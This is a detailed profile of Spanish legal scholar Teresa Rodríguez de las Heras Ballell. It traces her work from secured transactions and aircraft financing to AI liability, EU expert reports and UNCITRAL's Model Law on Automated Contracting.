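# Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell: commercial-law professor and adviser on AI law

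## Who is Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell?

Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell is a Spanish legal scholar who works on commercial law and the private law of artificial intelligence. She is a full professor at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid (UC3M) and, since 23 September 2025, President of the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that proposes rules and guidance for European law. She also directs a research chair on AI that UC3M and Microsoft created in 2024. She first worked on electronic marketplaces and aircraft financing, and now works mainly on contracts that AI systems make and on who pays when such systems cause harm. Her official ELI biography also lists work as an arbitrator, a delegate of Spain at the United Nations and a member of three European expert groups.

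### Commercial law and the bodies that draft it

Commercial law is the private law of business dealings, such as sales, credit, companies and transport. Private law governs what people and firms owe one another, while public law governs the powers of the state. A commercial lawyer asks whether a contract exists, whom it binds, who bears the loss if the goods arrive broken, and who gets what when a debtor becomes insolvent. Spain treats commercial law as a separate discipline, with a Commercial Code alongside its Civil Code.

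Much of her earlier work is on secured transactions, a branch of commercial law. A secured transaction is a loan or credit sale in which the creditor may take a named asset if the debtor does not pay. Suppose an airline borrows €50 million from a bank to buy an aircraft, then fails. It owes another €150 million to suppliers and other lenders, and has only the aircraft, now worth €40 million, and €20 million in other assets left. If the bank has no security, all the creditors share €60 million against €200 million of debt, and the bank recovers €15 million. If the bank has security over the aircraft, it takes the €40 million first and claims its remaining €10 million alongside the others, recovering another €1.25 million. The other creditors' share falls from €45 million to €18.75 million.

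Security makes banks more willing to lend, but at the expense of unsecured creditors. Secured creditors therefore usually have to make their rights public, often in a register that later lenders can check. Aircraft complicate this because they cross borders, and a right that is valid in Madrid may have little effect where the aircraft lands. The Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty on creditors' rights in mobile equipment, addresses the problem by creating an international right that participating states recognise. Creditors record this right over aircraft in an electronic register, and the earlier entry generally has priority.

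A treaty of this kind binds the states that join it. Soft law consists of principles, model rules and guidance that nobody has to follow. It takes effect only when a legislature copies it, a judge uses it to fill a gap in the law, or two firms write it into their contract. A model law is a text written for states to enact as their own law, with or without changes.

In her teaching material *Interface between UNCITRAL arbitration and e-commerce texts*, for example, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (2024) took delegates through a model rule on "originals". Where a law requires an original document, the rule accepts an electronic record if there is reliable assurance that the information has stayed intact since it was first generated in final form, and if it can be displayed to the person entitled to see it. The rule changes the law only in states that enact it, so other states may still require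 paper.

That rule comes from UNCITRAL, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts treaties and model laws. States negotiate these through delegates in working groups. UNIDROIT, the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law, is an older intergovernmental body in Rome, outside the United Nations. It typically asks a group of experts for a first draft, then passes it to governments. Its best-known treaty in this field is the Cape Town Convention. The ELI, founded in 2011, has no power to make treaties. Its members are judges, practising lawyers, academics and institutions, and everything it publishes is soft law. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell has worked in all three, so most of the texts she has helped shape are not binding until others adopt them.

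### Education and posts at UC3M

Nearly all the information below about her education comes from two CVs she wrote herself. The Universidad de los Andes' *Résumé* dates from about 2019, when she was teaching a yearly course at that university in Bogotá. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Curriculum Vitae* is from 2022 or 2023. They agree on the main dates, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are not independent sources.

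She earned degrees in law and business administration at UC3M in 1999, and the university gave her its prize for the best academic record. She then completed a master's in private law in 2001, which is listed only in the later CV. She received her doctorate in law from UC3M in 2005. The examiners unanimously gave her thesis the highest mark, and it also won the extraordinary doctoral prize, which Spanish universities reserve for a few of their best theses. She dates the prize to 2007 in her Universidad de los Andes résumé.

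The year she graduated, she also won first prize in the Freshfields–Financial Times award for the best business-law student in Spain (Freshfields is a London law firm), and she was a finalist for the European title. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' web page *Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell* repeats the Spanish prize, but this adds little confirmation because learned societies commonly take such lists from their members.

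In 2003 she won a prize for the best paper at a Spanish congress on competition law, which she had studied at Fordham University in New York the year before. In 2010 she and Manuel Alba Fernández took a runner-up prize for a paper on credit-rating agencies. They treated the agencies as trusted third parties and examined their liability to people who had no contract with them. Liability outside contract later became a central problem in her work on AI. UC3M's Social Council gave her an award for research excellence in 2013. In 2014 a prize from Santander and UCLA gave her a place on an executive course for women in university administration.

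She has taught at UC3M since 1999, from undergraduate to doctoral level. For most of that time her rank was *profesora titular*, roughly a tenured associate professor. Neither CV has a starting date for that post. By about 2019 Spain's research evaluation system had recognised two six-year periods of her research, 2002–2007 and 2008–2013, and she had supervised three doctoral students who defended their theses. From 2014 to 2016 she led a national research project on modernising the Spanish law of secured transactions.

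She was deputy vice-rector for equality and cooperation from 2008 to 2010 and again in 2014–2015, then deputy vice-rector for international relations and cooperation from 2015 until June 2019. A vice-rector runs one area of a Spanish university's administration under the rector, and a deputy assists. These dates also come only from her own account.

UC3M opened the competition for the post of full professor on 4 December 2023, and its rector, Ángel Arias Hernández, appointed her on 26 June 2024. Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE), published the appointment on 6 July in BOE's *Resolución de 26 de junio de 2024* (2024). Her entry carries the code CU, for *catedráticas y catedráticos*, the highest rank, although the list is headed *profesores titulares*, the rank of the two colleagues below her. BOE's *Resolución de 11 de julio de 2024* (2024) made a correction, which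 for her changed only the year of the public hiring quota that the post came from, from 2023 to 2021.

*Catedrática* means full professor, the title she used in English on her slides for UNCITRAL in October 2024. The English translation of an article she published in 2026 mistakenly gives her title as "senior lecturer".

### The research chair on AI

The AI chair is a research and training programme, separate from her professorship, which is a civil-service post. The chair's full title is "Cátedra Microsoft–UC3M sobre Inteligencia Artificial: Fundamentos y Horizontes" ("Artificial Intelligence: Foundations and Horizons"). The Universidad Carlos III de Madrid (UC3M) announced it on 6 November 2024 and reprinted the news in its *UpDate de Actividades*. Microsoft is the partner, under a collaboration agreement for joint research on responsible AI. The university did not give the day the agreement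 was signed, the amount of funding or its terms.

The chair's stated subject is "frontier models", the most advanced AI systems of the day. Its themes include democracy, access to justice, competition, privacy, contracts and liability. The university promised studies, position papers, proposals for good practice and courses for students.

As the chair's director, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell spoke about regulation. She wanted to study how current regulatory strategies work, identify where they fall short as the technology advances, measure how rules affect markets and innovation, and design more adaptable forms of regulation. Gabriel López, Microsoft's director of institutional relations in Spain, spoke about adoption, competitiveness and young people's job prospects. The two aims are compatible, but Microsoft sells the technology whose regulation the chair studies, and anyone weighing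 the chair's proposals would want to know the terms of the funding. Her 2025 biography for a notaries' event, Notariado's *Teresa Rodríguez-de-las-Heras Ballell*, gives the chair's title without Microsoft's name.

### Oxford, Rome and New Orleans

Her CVs list well over a dozen stays at foreign universities and institutes, many of them a month or less. A few matter for her subject, especially two in 2006, the year after her doctorate. From mid-January to mid-April she worked on security interests in personal property at Oxford under Sir Roy Goode, who had chaired the committee that drafted the Cape Town Convention at the 2001 conference and wrote the official commentary on it. Five days later she began two months at UNIDROIT in Rome, the institution that produced the Convention, where she studied the treaty under Herbert Kronke, then UNIDROIT's Secretary-General.

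In January 2008 she spent a month at the University of Tokyo, working on a research project about soft law and the relationship between the state and the market. This was well before she drafted any soft law for the ELI.

She then went to Tulane University Law School in New Orleans, where she was a visiting scholar from January to May 2012 on a grant from a Spanish savings-bank foundation. She returned in the autumn of 2013 to teach as James J. Coleman Sr. Distinguished Visiting Professor of Law. Her European Law Institute biography mentions the professorship, but the only source for the 2012 stay is her own CV.

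In the autumn term of 2017 she held a "Chair of Excellence" at Harris Manchester College, Oxford. It lasted only that term and, according to the fuller entry in the Austrian Academy of Sciences CV, was part of a programme of UC3M and the bank Santander. Short biographies call it a "Chair of Excellence at Oxford University", which sounds like a permanent professorship. In 2016 and 2017 she had already taken part in workshops at the college, run with UNIDROIT's foundation, on measuring the economic effect of commercial-law reform and on designing and running electronic registers. Electronic registers bring together the two halves of her career, because modern secured loans depend on registers, which are now computer systems.

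UNIDROIT made her its Sir Roy Goode Scholar for 2021–2022, fifteen years after she had worked under Goode. It also appointed her its correspondent for Spain in June 2022 and, according to the Notariado biography, has extended the appointment to 2028. She was an academic visitor at Cambridge in 2022–2023.

### Legal practice and the Austrian Academy

Alongside her university work, she has practised law, mostly in settling disputes. She is an arbitrator at the Madrid Court of Arbitration, so parties to a commercial dispute can have her decide it instead of a judge. Her CVs also list the Spanish Court of Arbitration and disputes over internet addresses ending in .es. She was of counsel, an adviser to a law firm who is not a partner, at Andersen from 2019 to 2021 and at Broseta from 2022. Her CVs are the only source for the law-firm posts. It is unclear whether she is still at Broseta, because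 the later CV stops in 2022 or 2023 and her ELI biography mentions no law firm.

She has also sat on the advertising tribunal run by Autocontrol, the Spanish advertising industry's self-regulation body. Her Universidad de los Andes résumé dates her membership to 2014–2018. Her later CV lists it among her other work without dates, so it is safer to assume that her membership ended in 2018.

She became a corresponding member of the Austrian Academy of Sciences in 2023, in its division for the humanities and social sciences. The academy gives this form of membership to scholars who work abroad. Its page, which is first-hand evidence of her membership, lists her under both Cambridge and UC3M, although she was only visiting Cambridge and held her post in Madrid throughout.

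## How did her work move from commercial law to AI?

The change was gradual. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's *List of Publications*, which runs to 2021, includes a 2006 paper on liability for defective software in commercial contracts and a 2012 chapter on recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or contacts to users. The first title on the list to mention AI dates from 2019. The software she wrote about also took on a steadily larger role in commerce. At first it hosted markets, later it monitored assets and collected debts, and by the 2020s it made contracts.

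### Marketplaces and aircraft

Her first book, *El régimen jurídico de los Mercados Electrónicos Cerrados* (2006), is about the law of closed electronic marketplaces, which are websites where only member firms can trade with one another. A carmaker might use one to buy parts from approved suppliers. The members' rights depend largely on their contracts with the operator, so a supplier that the operator shuts out may lose its main customers and have little recourse beyond its contract. She addressed such exclusion directly in a 2014 article on refusal to deal in electronic markets.

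The second line of work led to a 2012 book on security interests in aircraft, *Las garantías mobiliarias sobre equipo aeronáutico en el comercio internacional*, six years after her research stays in Oxford and Rome. The book covers the Cape Town Convention and the protocol that applies it to aircraft. UNIDROIT's Secretary-General, José Angelo Estrella-Faria, wrote the preface.

The Convention creates an international right, called the "international interest", that does not depend on where the aircraft is. It requires a written agreement that identifies the aircraft, and either the debtor must be situated in a participating state or the aircraft must be registered in one. Secured loans, leases, and sales in which the seller keeps title until payment all qualify.

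Suppose Bank A lends to an airline and enters its interest in the international register on 1 March. In June the airline offers the same aircraft to Bank B as security. Bank B can search the register by the manufacturer's serial number, and if it lends anyway, it ranks second in every participating state. If Bank A had forgotten to register, Bank B would rank first, even if it knew about the earlier loan. The rule is harsh, but it means courts don't have to determine what each lender knew.

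If the airline then stops paying, Bank A may take the aircraft and sell or lease it, provided the airline agreed to this in the contract. Under the aircraft protocol, the airline can also sign an irrevocable authorisation in advance that lets the bank have the aircraft struck off the national register and flown out of the country. Lenders usually have trouble recovering aircraft when an airline is insolvent, but in states that choose the protocol's strictest option, the insolvency administrator must cure the defaults or hand over the aircraft within a fixed period.

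A lender's protection therefore depends on each state's choices, including whether the lender must go to court before repossessing. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell followed Spain's choices in articles from 2014 to 2017. Protection also depends on whether the authorities are willing to apply the treaty. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, foreign leasing companies could not recover hundreds of aircraft from Russia, even though Russia is a party to the Convention.

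She also wrote about extending the system to mining, agricultural and construction equipment through a new protocol. Her Universidad de los Andes résumé says she worked on the protocol as a member of UNIDROIT's study group and then as a Spanish delegate. An excavator is worth far less than an airliner, and a lender may have thousands of them on scattered sites, so sending inspectors to each one would cost more than the loan earns. Cheap sensors let lenders monitor the equipment remotely, and here her work on commercial law starts to overlap with her work on AI.

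### Platforms as private regulators

She returned to electronic markets in *The Legal Anatomy of Electronic Platforms* (2017), when the EU was considering whether online platforms needed their own law. Her first conclusion was that rules designed for individual transactions do not cover what she calls the platform's "institutional dimension". Besides introducing buyers to sellers, an operator admits members, writes the rules and punishes those who break them. Legislation would therefore have to set out the operator's duties, such as transparency and the protection of users.

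Her second conclusion concerned liability. EU law divided online service providers into two groups and gave those that merely carried or stored other people's material a conditional shield from liability. She found that platform operators did not fit this division well, and proposed a common liability regime and uniform criteria for deciding when an operator counts as an intermediary. Third, she wanted lawmakers to consider shared concepts and standards for ratings, listings and recommendations, and to clarify who is liable when these go wrong. Software computes the ratings and recommendations that members rely on when they deal with strangers.

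In slides for an UNCITRAL event, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell drew the structure as a central operator, a membership agreement between the operator and each user, and a community of users who deal with one another. She listed "regulate trade" among the operator's roles. This is essentially the closed marketplace of 2006 on a much larger scale.

### Watching an asset and enforcing the debt

The subtitle of *A technological transformation of secured transactions law* (2017) lists three tasks: visibility, monitoring and enforcement. A lender wants others to see its right, wants to know what is happening to the asset, and wants to be paid. UNCITRAL included the article in its *Reference Materials* for a colloquium on digital finance.

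A year later she published *Digital technology-based solutions for enhanced effectiveness of secured transactions law* (2018). Its subtitle, "The Road to Perfection?", is a pun on "perfection", the American term for the step that makes a security right effective against third parties. She imagined a system in which connected assets would send data to an automatic register, perhaps on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept on many computers. AI would detect departures from the agreed terms. Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed steps when set conditions occur, would help to prevent breaches and enforce the lender's remedies. In the second half of the article, she asks whether existing law is ready for these technologies.

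Her 2023 slides *Impact of technologies on traditional civil procedures and enforcement of creditor's claims* include a diagram by her frequent co-author Jorge Feliu Rey of one such arrangement, which links a machine, its provider, two banks and a smart contract. It might work as follows, using invented figures.

A builder pays €40 an hour to use an excavator. A sensor counts 150 hours in March, and an "oracle", a service that feeds outside data into a smart contract, passes on the figure. The contract calculates the €6,000 fee and requests it from the builder's bank, which pays the provider's bank. The provider also receives maintenance data, so it knows whether anyone is looking after the machine. If the payment does not arrive, the contract triggers a starter interrupt that prevents the engine from starting again, without anyone visiting the site or going to court.

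Whether this is an improvement depends on why the money did not arrive. The builder may be hiding from its creditors. But the sensor may have counted 510 hours instead of 150, or the builder may be withholding payment because the excavator is defective. A court might hear those arguments before letting the provider act, whereas the program stops the machine first. Without an excavator, the builder may miss a deadline and lose far more than €6,000. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell lists excessive and irreversible enforcement, and the lack of human oversight, among the main risks. Her remedies, a way to complain and a way to suspend the system, are sensible. But a complaint is of little use unless someone deals with it before the losses mount up, and the slides set no deadline for a response.

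Registers raise a similar question about how far the law should trust a machine. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell addressed European land registrars in December 2017. In *Legal security in real property*, she described registers that update themselves and proposed a "general enabling legal framework" based on functional equivalence, the principle that an electronic process has the same legal effect as a paper one if it does the same job. More specific rules would then base a register's legal effects on either its legal design or the reliability of its technology. The word "enabling" has since become central to her argument about AI.

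Digital assets also raised the old problem of location in a new form. Her 2023 slides describe a hacked cryptocurrency exchange based in country X, with offline wallets in countries Y and Z and customers elsewhere. Unlike an aircraft, a bitcoin has no physical location. A court that wants to seize bitcoin must decide where it is, whether the law treats it as property, what it is worth and who can transfer it. She recommends requiring debtors and third parties to disclose information and cooperate, and having experts help the court.

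### From connected machines to AI

Her article *Legal challenges of artificial intelligence* (2019) brought these concerns together. It treats AI as the leading example of a second generation of digital technologies, alongside advanced robotics, connected devices and distributed ledgers. She argues that as these technologies accumulate and combine, they create problems that lawmakers did not foresee. She identifies what is disruptive about AI, then assesses the effect on existing legal principles, rules and concepts.

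The method can be tried out on the excavator. If a program enforces a debt automatically, the creditor no longer has to decide to act, so there is no chance to persuade the creditor to wait. If the program also learns from data, its maker may not be able to predict what it will do. This is a problem for negligence law, because negligence usually depends on what a careful person could have foreseen. In her 2023 slides, an automated decision involves an operator, a provider of the system, a data provider, the person affected and various third parties. If a credit-scoring system turns down a borrower because of outdated records, the borrower may not know whom to sue.

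Also in 2019, she published the book *Challenges of Fintech to Financial Regulatory Strategies*, in which she pursued the same interest in regulating new technology, this time in finance.

Her articles then turned to contracts and harm. She wrote a chapter for *The New Shapes of Digital Vulnerability in European Private Law* (2024), edited by Crea and De Franceschi, on how digital vulnerability bears on harmonised rules for algorithmic contracts, which are contracts that software helps to make or carry out. The editors placed it in the part of the book on areas beyond consumer law, which suits her subject, since a small firm facing a large platform's pricing software may be about as exposed as a consumer.

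*Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act* (2025) examines how the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, and liability rules proposed by the European Commission apply to systems that produce text, images and other content. The Commission has since withdrawn one of those proposals, the AI Liability Directive. The article came out of "Responsible Algorithms", a project she led with funding from the foundation of the Spanish bank BBVA. By then she had also worked for the Commission on liability and for UNCITRAL on automated contracts.

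### Four ways to govern AI

She gives the fullest statement of her present views in an interview in the European Land Registry Association (ELRA)'s 2025 newsletter, published in February 2026. In the interview, she sorts AI governance into four models.

| Model | What it consists of | Her examples | Its use alongside the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Rules that companies write for themselves | Microsoft's Responsible AI Standards, Google's AI Principles | Adapts the law to a sector and covers details it leaves open |
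| Soft law | Non-binding principles, model rules and guidance | OECD AI Principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Builds agreement before legislation and helps people apply it afterwards |
| Technical standards | Specifications for products and processes | ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management | Gives companies benchmarks for compliance |
| Binding law | Prohibitions and duties | The Council of Europe's AI convention, the AI Act | Sets the obligations themselves |

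She distinguishes soft law from company codes because private businesses do not write it. A judge may also use it to decide how careful a firm should have been. Soft law is quicker to adopt and easier to amend than legislation, and states that cannot agree on a treaty can often agree on principles. But she says binding rules are necessary in many cases, for instance to protect rights, correct market failures or prohibit unacceptable practices.

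The AI Act is her main example of binding law. It regulates AI by intended use, banning some uses and imposing heavier duties on "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment and credit scoring. She praises the EU for leading the way, yet concludes that a "single, isolated hard-law approach" has proved "unsuccessful and insufficient". Her evidence is that companies need harmonised standards and official guidelines to know how to comply with the Act, and that some of these were late.

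This is good evidence that binding law depends on the other models, but weaker evidence that it has failed, because the Act was always meant to work with standards. The Act itself provides for them, and a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. One could blame the delay on the standards bodies, or on legislators who set dates before anyone knew whether the standards would be ready.

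The delay led the Commission to propose, in November 2025, postponing the core high-risk duties. Many of them were due to apply in August 2026, and the proposal allowed for a delay until December 2027 at the latest. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell calls this an "unfortunate decision", although at the time of the interview the European Parliament and the Council still had to approve the proposal. Her criticism is mild. She accepts that missing standards were part of the reason and does not explain how companies should have complied on the original date without them.

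### Enabling rules during a "regulatory pause"

The postponement was part of a wider change in Brussels. The Commission of 2019–2024 produced a large body of digital law, and its successor has promised to simplify. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, made much of the case for simplifying in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Small firms, unlike large ones, often cannot afford the lawyers this requires. He also objected to laws that dictate business practices in advance to avert possible risks, citing the AI Act as an example. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

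In *El 15º aniversario de la fundación del European Law Institute* (2026), an article for the Spanish notaries' magazine *Escritura Pública*, she describes the earlier regulatory activity as excessive. She says the concerns of Draghi and of Enrico Letta, who wrote a parallel report on the single market, are legitimate, and she considers a "regulatory pause" wise. But she rejects paralysis or a European withdrawal from the international debate on AI, and considers passivity as harmful as a misguided response.

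Her alternative is more enabling rules, meaning private-law rules that make transactions possible and predictable. For example, a purchasing program might order 10,000 valves when its owner wanted 1,000. A rule on whether the order binds the owner lets both firms know their legal position before they trade, and they can usually agree on different terms. She told ELRA that such rules "are not a burden but a catalyst". She wants the EU to prepare its private law for an economy of AI agents, and sees this as part of Europe's digital sovereignty.

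Draghi's report partly agrees with this. It proposed a new EU-wide legal form for innovative companies, with harmonised rules on company law and insolvency, which is an enabling rule in her sense. They differ more sharply over the AI Act, where he wanted the high-risk duties paused and she regrets the delay.

Her argument is strongest where firms now face 27 national answers to the same question, or no clear answer. But enabling rules also have costs. If the law makes the owner of the purchasing program pay for the extra valves, the owner will want insurance, tests and perhaps a person to check large orders. That may well be the right result, but she doesn't estimate the burden in either text. Her claim that such rules speed up innovation is plausible for contract law and harder to judge for liability.

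### The hybrid society and existential risk

Her other recent proposal is more speculative. Early in 2026 she published *The Next Frontier for Private Law*, an editorial in the *Journal of European Consumer and Market Law*. Its subtitle refers to legal fictions for an "AI-Human Hybrid Society". A legal fiction is something the law treats as true for a particular purpose, as when it treats a company as a person so that the company can own property. She told ELRA that "hybridisation" is an imaginary scenario for testing rules and developing such fictions, and that it means more than a further refinement of the digital economy.

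In that account the hybrid society is a thought experiment. In her *Escritura Pública* article she goes a little further and calls for a legal framework that "anticipates" hybrid societies, which sounds closer to a forecast. She also criticises the view of AI as a mere product or instrument. She does not say in either text that AI systems should have legal personality, and it would be a mistake to read that into the word "hybrid".

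She mentions existential risk once, in the same article. She describes three kinds of fragility in the present world: of the planet, of human beings and of the rule of law. Under the second, she writes that with AI people face a choice between imagining utopian futures and fearing the most dystopian ones, which "even harbour a genuine existential risk". The word "genuine" suggests that she takes the danger seriously, but she gives no probability, does not say how a catastrophe might happen and proposes no way to prevent one. The dangers she discusses in relation to AI governance are unequal markets, the concentration of corporate power and the strain on the rule of law.

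## What has she done for the European Commission and UNCITRAL?

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell has worked for the European Commission and UNCITRAL both as an expert, giving her own opinion, and as a delegate, speaking for a government. Neither role means that she authored the resulting texts. Nearly all of them are collective works, and the records rarely show who contributed what.

### The 2019 report on liability

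According to her Universidad de los Andes résumé, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell joined the New Technologies formation of the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in June 2018, the month the formation first met. The Commission had set up the group that March, with a second formation to deal with the EU's existing directive on defective products. The 16 members of the New Technologies formation had to judge whether liability law in Europe was adequate for AI, advanced robots and connected devices, and recommend changes if it was not. The Commission limited them to liability outside contract, such as a pedestrian's claim after a driverless car hits them.

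They met ten times up to May 2019, and the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies published their findings that November in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). They concluded that national laws gave victims at least basic protection, but that some people would go uncompensated without good reason. In one of their examples, a surgical robot injures a patient through a malfunction nobody could have foreseen. The hospital is not at fault because it took every precaution, but it would have to pay if a human surgeon had made a comparable mistake.

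The group's main proposal for dangerous technology was strict liability, or liability without fault. It reserved this mainly for technology that operates in non-private places and may typically cause significant harm. In another of its examples, a robot carrying heavy parts leaves the factory and hits a passer-by, who could claim compensation from the factory without proving that anyone had been careless. The surgical robot would normally fall outside strict liability because it stays in one place and endangers few people. The group proposed that the hospital instead be liable for the robot as it would be for a surgeon.

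Strict liability would fall on the "operator", whom the group defined as the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from it. The experts found "owner" and "user" unhelpful for products that depend on a company long after the sale. The owner of a driverless car decides when and where to go, but the company behind the car keeps updating its maps and software. The group would hold liable whichever of them has more control over the risk. That is fair in principle, but an injured pedestrian can't easily find out how the two share control, so the group preferred legislators to name the liable operator in advance.

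The group kept the general rule that victims must prove what caused their harm, with several exceptions. If a defendant broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, the burden of proving causation, fault or a defect could shift to the defendant. The burden of proving fault or a defect could also shift if meeting it would be disproportionately difficult or expensive for the victim. For causation, a court would weigh factors such as how likely the technology was to have contributed to the harm and how far anyone could trace its workings afterwards.

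Tracing requires records, so producers would have to build in logging where proportionate. Suppose two driverless cars exchange signals about which should enter a lane first, and then collide. The owner of car A refuses to hand over its log. The court would presume, unless she proved otherwise, that car A signalled for the other car to go first and then went itself. If car A had never recorded the signals and she had to pay only because the log was missing, she could recover the money from the producer. The group would not require logs from a child's AI doll, since they would record the child's conversations for little benefit.

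The group also considered whether AI needs legal personality and concluded that, for liability, it does not. If a driverless car were liable for its own accidents, someone would have to fund or insure it. Victims would seek compensation from the people responsible for the car if that money fell short, and would be no better off than under the ordinary rules if it was enough. The experts took no position on other uses of legal personality, such as an AI on a company board, so their conclusion does not conflict with her later interest in legal fictions.

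Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the group put too many different technologies under one heading and relied too much on rules of evidence. They also thought the line between high and low risk could cause legal uncertainty, and criticised the outright rejection of electronic personhood. Their point about uncertainty is strong, since the group wrote that strict liability suits objects of "a certain minimum weight" moving at "a certain minimum speed" but gave no figures for either. The objection about variety is weaker, because the group said that no single solution would fit every technology.

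The report's annex lists Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell as a member but does not show who drafted what. At a workshop in Rome in May 2019, she named five disruptive features of AI: autonomy, complexity, opacity, vulnerability and dependence on data (UNIDROIT, 2019). All five are among the seven in the group's first finding. She may have brought the list to the group or taken it from the group's work.

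### What became EU law

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault led to what the system did. These rules were close to the group's approach to evidence, but the Commission left strict liability for operators to a later review.

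In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it has since done so. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Later in the month that interview appeared, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

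The other proposal, a revised Product Liability Directive, became law as Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It covers AI systems and other digital products, and according to EUbusiness, victims can claim for losses including personal injury, property damage and damage to data. Manufacturers are liable for defects that arise while they still control the product, for instance through updates. Courts can ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult. Both ideas are in the 2019 report. But the directive generally lets manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, a defence the group wanted to exclude for emerging digital technologies.

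The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have made the start date 10 December. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to "after 8 December". Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive.

The new directive covers individuals harmed by a defective product. It does not help a company that loses money or an applicant refused a loan by a biased system. Those claims still depend largely on national law, so withdrawing the other directive left a real gap.

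No record connects her personally with the wording of either directive. The Commission had the group's report before it made its proposals, and the proposals clearly resemble the report, but that shows at most that the group of 16 influenced them.

### Platforms and data contracts

She joined the expert group for the EU's Observatory on the Online Platform Economy on 31 August 2018, according to the same résumé. Its experts advised the Commission on how platforms treat the businesses that depend on them, a subject close to that of her first book. In 2020 and 2021 they published reports on topics such as how platforms use data and favour some sellers over others.

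Her third Commission group dealt with contracts for sharing data between businesses and for cloud computing. In 2025 it delivered model terms for data sharing and standard clauses for cloud contracts, because the Data Act, an EU law of 2023, required the Commission to recommend such texts. Neither set is legally binding. Her European Law Institute biography lists her as a member of both groups but does not specify which passages, if any, she wrote.

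### Spain's delegate at UNCITRAL

At UNCITRAL she has mainly represented Spain. She was a delegate to Working Group VI, on security interests, including at its December 2018 session in Vienna, and to Working Group I, on warehouse receipts. These receipts give the holder a right to stored goods, so a farmer can use one to borrow against a harvest. Her European Law Institute biography, which predates her presidency, then lists her as a delegate to Working Group IV, on electronic commerce, but gives no starting date.

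UNCITRAL's reports usually record views without attribution ("the view was expressed"), so they show that Spain attended but not what Spain or its delegate argued.

Her part is clearer in the 2019 Rome workshop, which UNIDROIT and UNCITRAL held jointly, where she spoke as an expert and chaired the panel on what happens when things go wrong. The panel proposed reviewing the existing rules on automated systems so that the law would recognise the acts of autonomous ones. It also proposed considering a rule on attribution, which determines whose act a system's output legally is. Recognition and attribution later became the core of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting. But the proposal came from the whole panel, and UNCITRAL's secretariat had been exploring the subject since 2018, after a proposal from Czechia, so calling the Model Law her idea would overstate her role. The panel also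 wanted standards for remedies that enforce themselves, such as a device that stops an excavator from starting, but UNCITRAL left them out.

The working group began drafting in autumn 2022. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2022) contains a draft principle that attributes a system's output to its operator, "the person who controls the automated system and benefits from its operation". This is essentially the test from the liability report, and it worked less well for contracts. A hacker who seized control of a system might become a party to its contracts. An online marketplace might control the software that thousands of firms use to trade without being a party to their contracts. The delegates therefore dropped the word "operator" and focused instead on the people making the contract.

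They also discussed an exception for errors that a firm had taken all reasonable measures to prevent. Opponents replied that machine-made contracts would then follow different rules from other contracts, and that a clear rule would give firms more reason to prevent mistakes. The exception was not kept in that form, but article 8 addresses the same problem.

UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on 11 July 2024. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December, without a vote, in a resolution also titled *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024).

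### An order nobody intended

The working group used the example of a "smart warehouse", where licensed software forecasts stock levels from sensor readings and orders goods from suppliers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the warehouse normally buys 400 boxes of bearings a month at €12 each. A sensor fails and reports empty shelves, so the software orders 40,000 boxes, and the supplier's software accepts within a second, which makes the bill €480,000 instead of €4,800.

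UNCITRAL (2025) published the Model Law with an official guide, and together they deal with the order in three steps. Under Article 5, on legal recognition, the warehouse cannot escape the contract solely because no person reviewed the order. It may still have other grounds for doing so, such as the national law on mistake.

Article 7 concerns attribution. If the two firms have agreed on a procedure, perhaps in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure determines whose act the order is. Otherwise, the order is attributed to the person who uses the system to place it. Here that is the warehouse, even though another company wrote the software. According to the guide, control and benefit, the two parts of the old definition of operator, may help to identify this person. The order was unexpected, but that does not affect attribution.

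Attribution leaves the warehouse in a weak position, though it does not settle who pays. Article 8 may help the warehouse. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the warehouse could not reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the warehouse did not expect it.

If the warehouse has bought 400 boxes every month for three years, an order a hundred times larger should make the supplier suspicious, and the warehouse has a good case for not paying. If the warehouse is a new customer, or its orders have ranged from 5,000 to 50,000, the supplier has little reason for suspicion, and the warehouse probably has to pay. The warehouse may also lose if the same sensor failed twice last month and nobody repaired it, because the warehouse could have expected the mistake. The Model Law doesn't cover claims against the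 software company.

The supplier's automatic acceptance raises a harder question. No person saw the order, so it is unclear who could have known it was a mistake. The delegates considered a rule for establishing a party's state of mind, possibly based on how the system was programmed and put into use, but they left the matter to judges.

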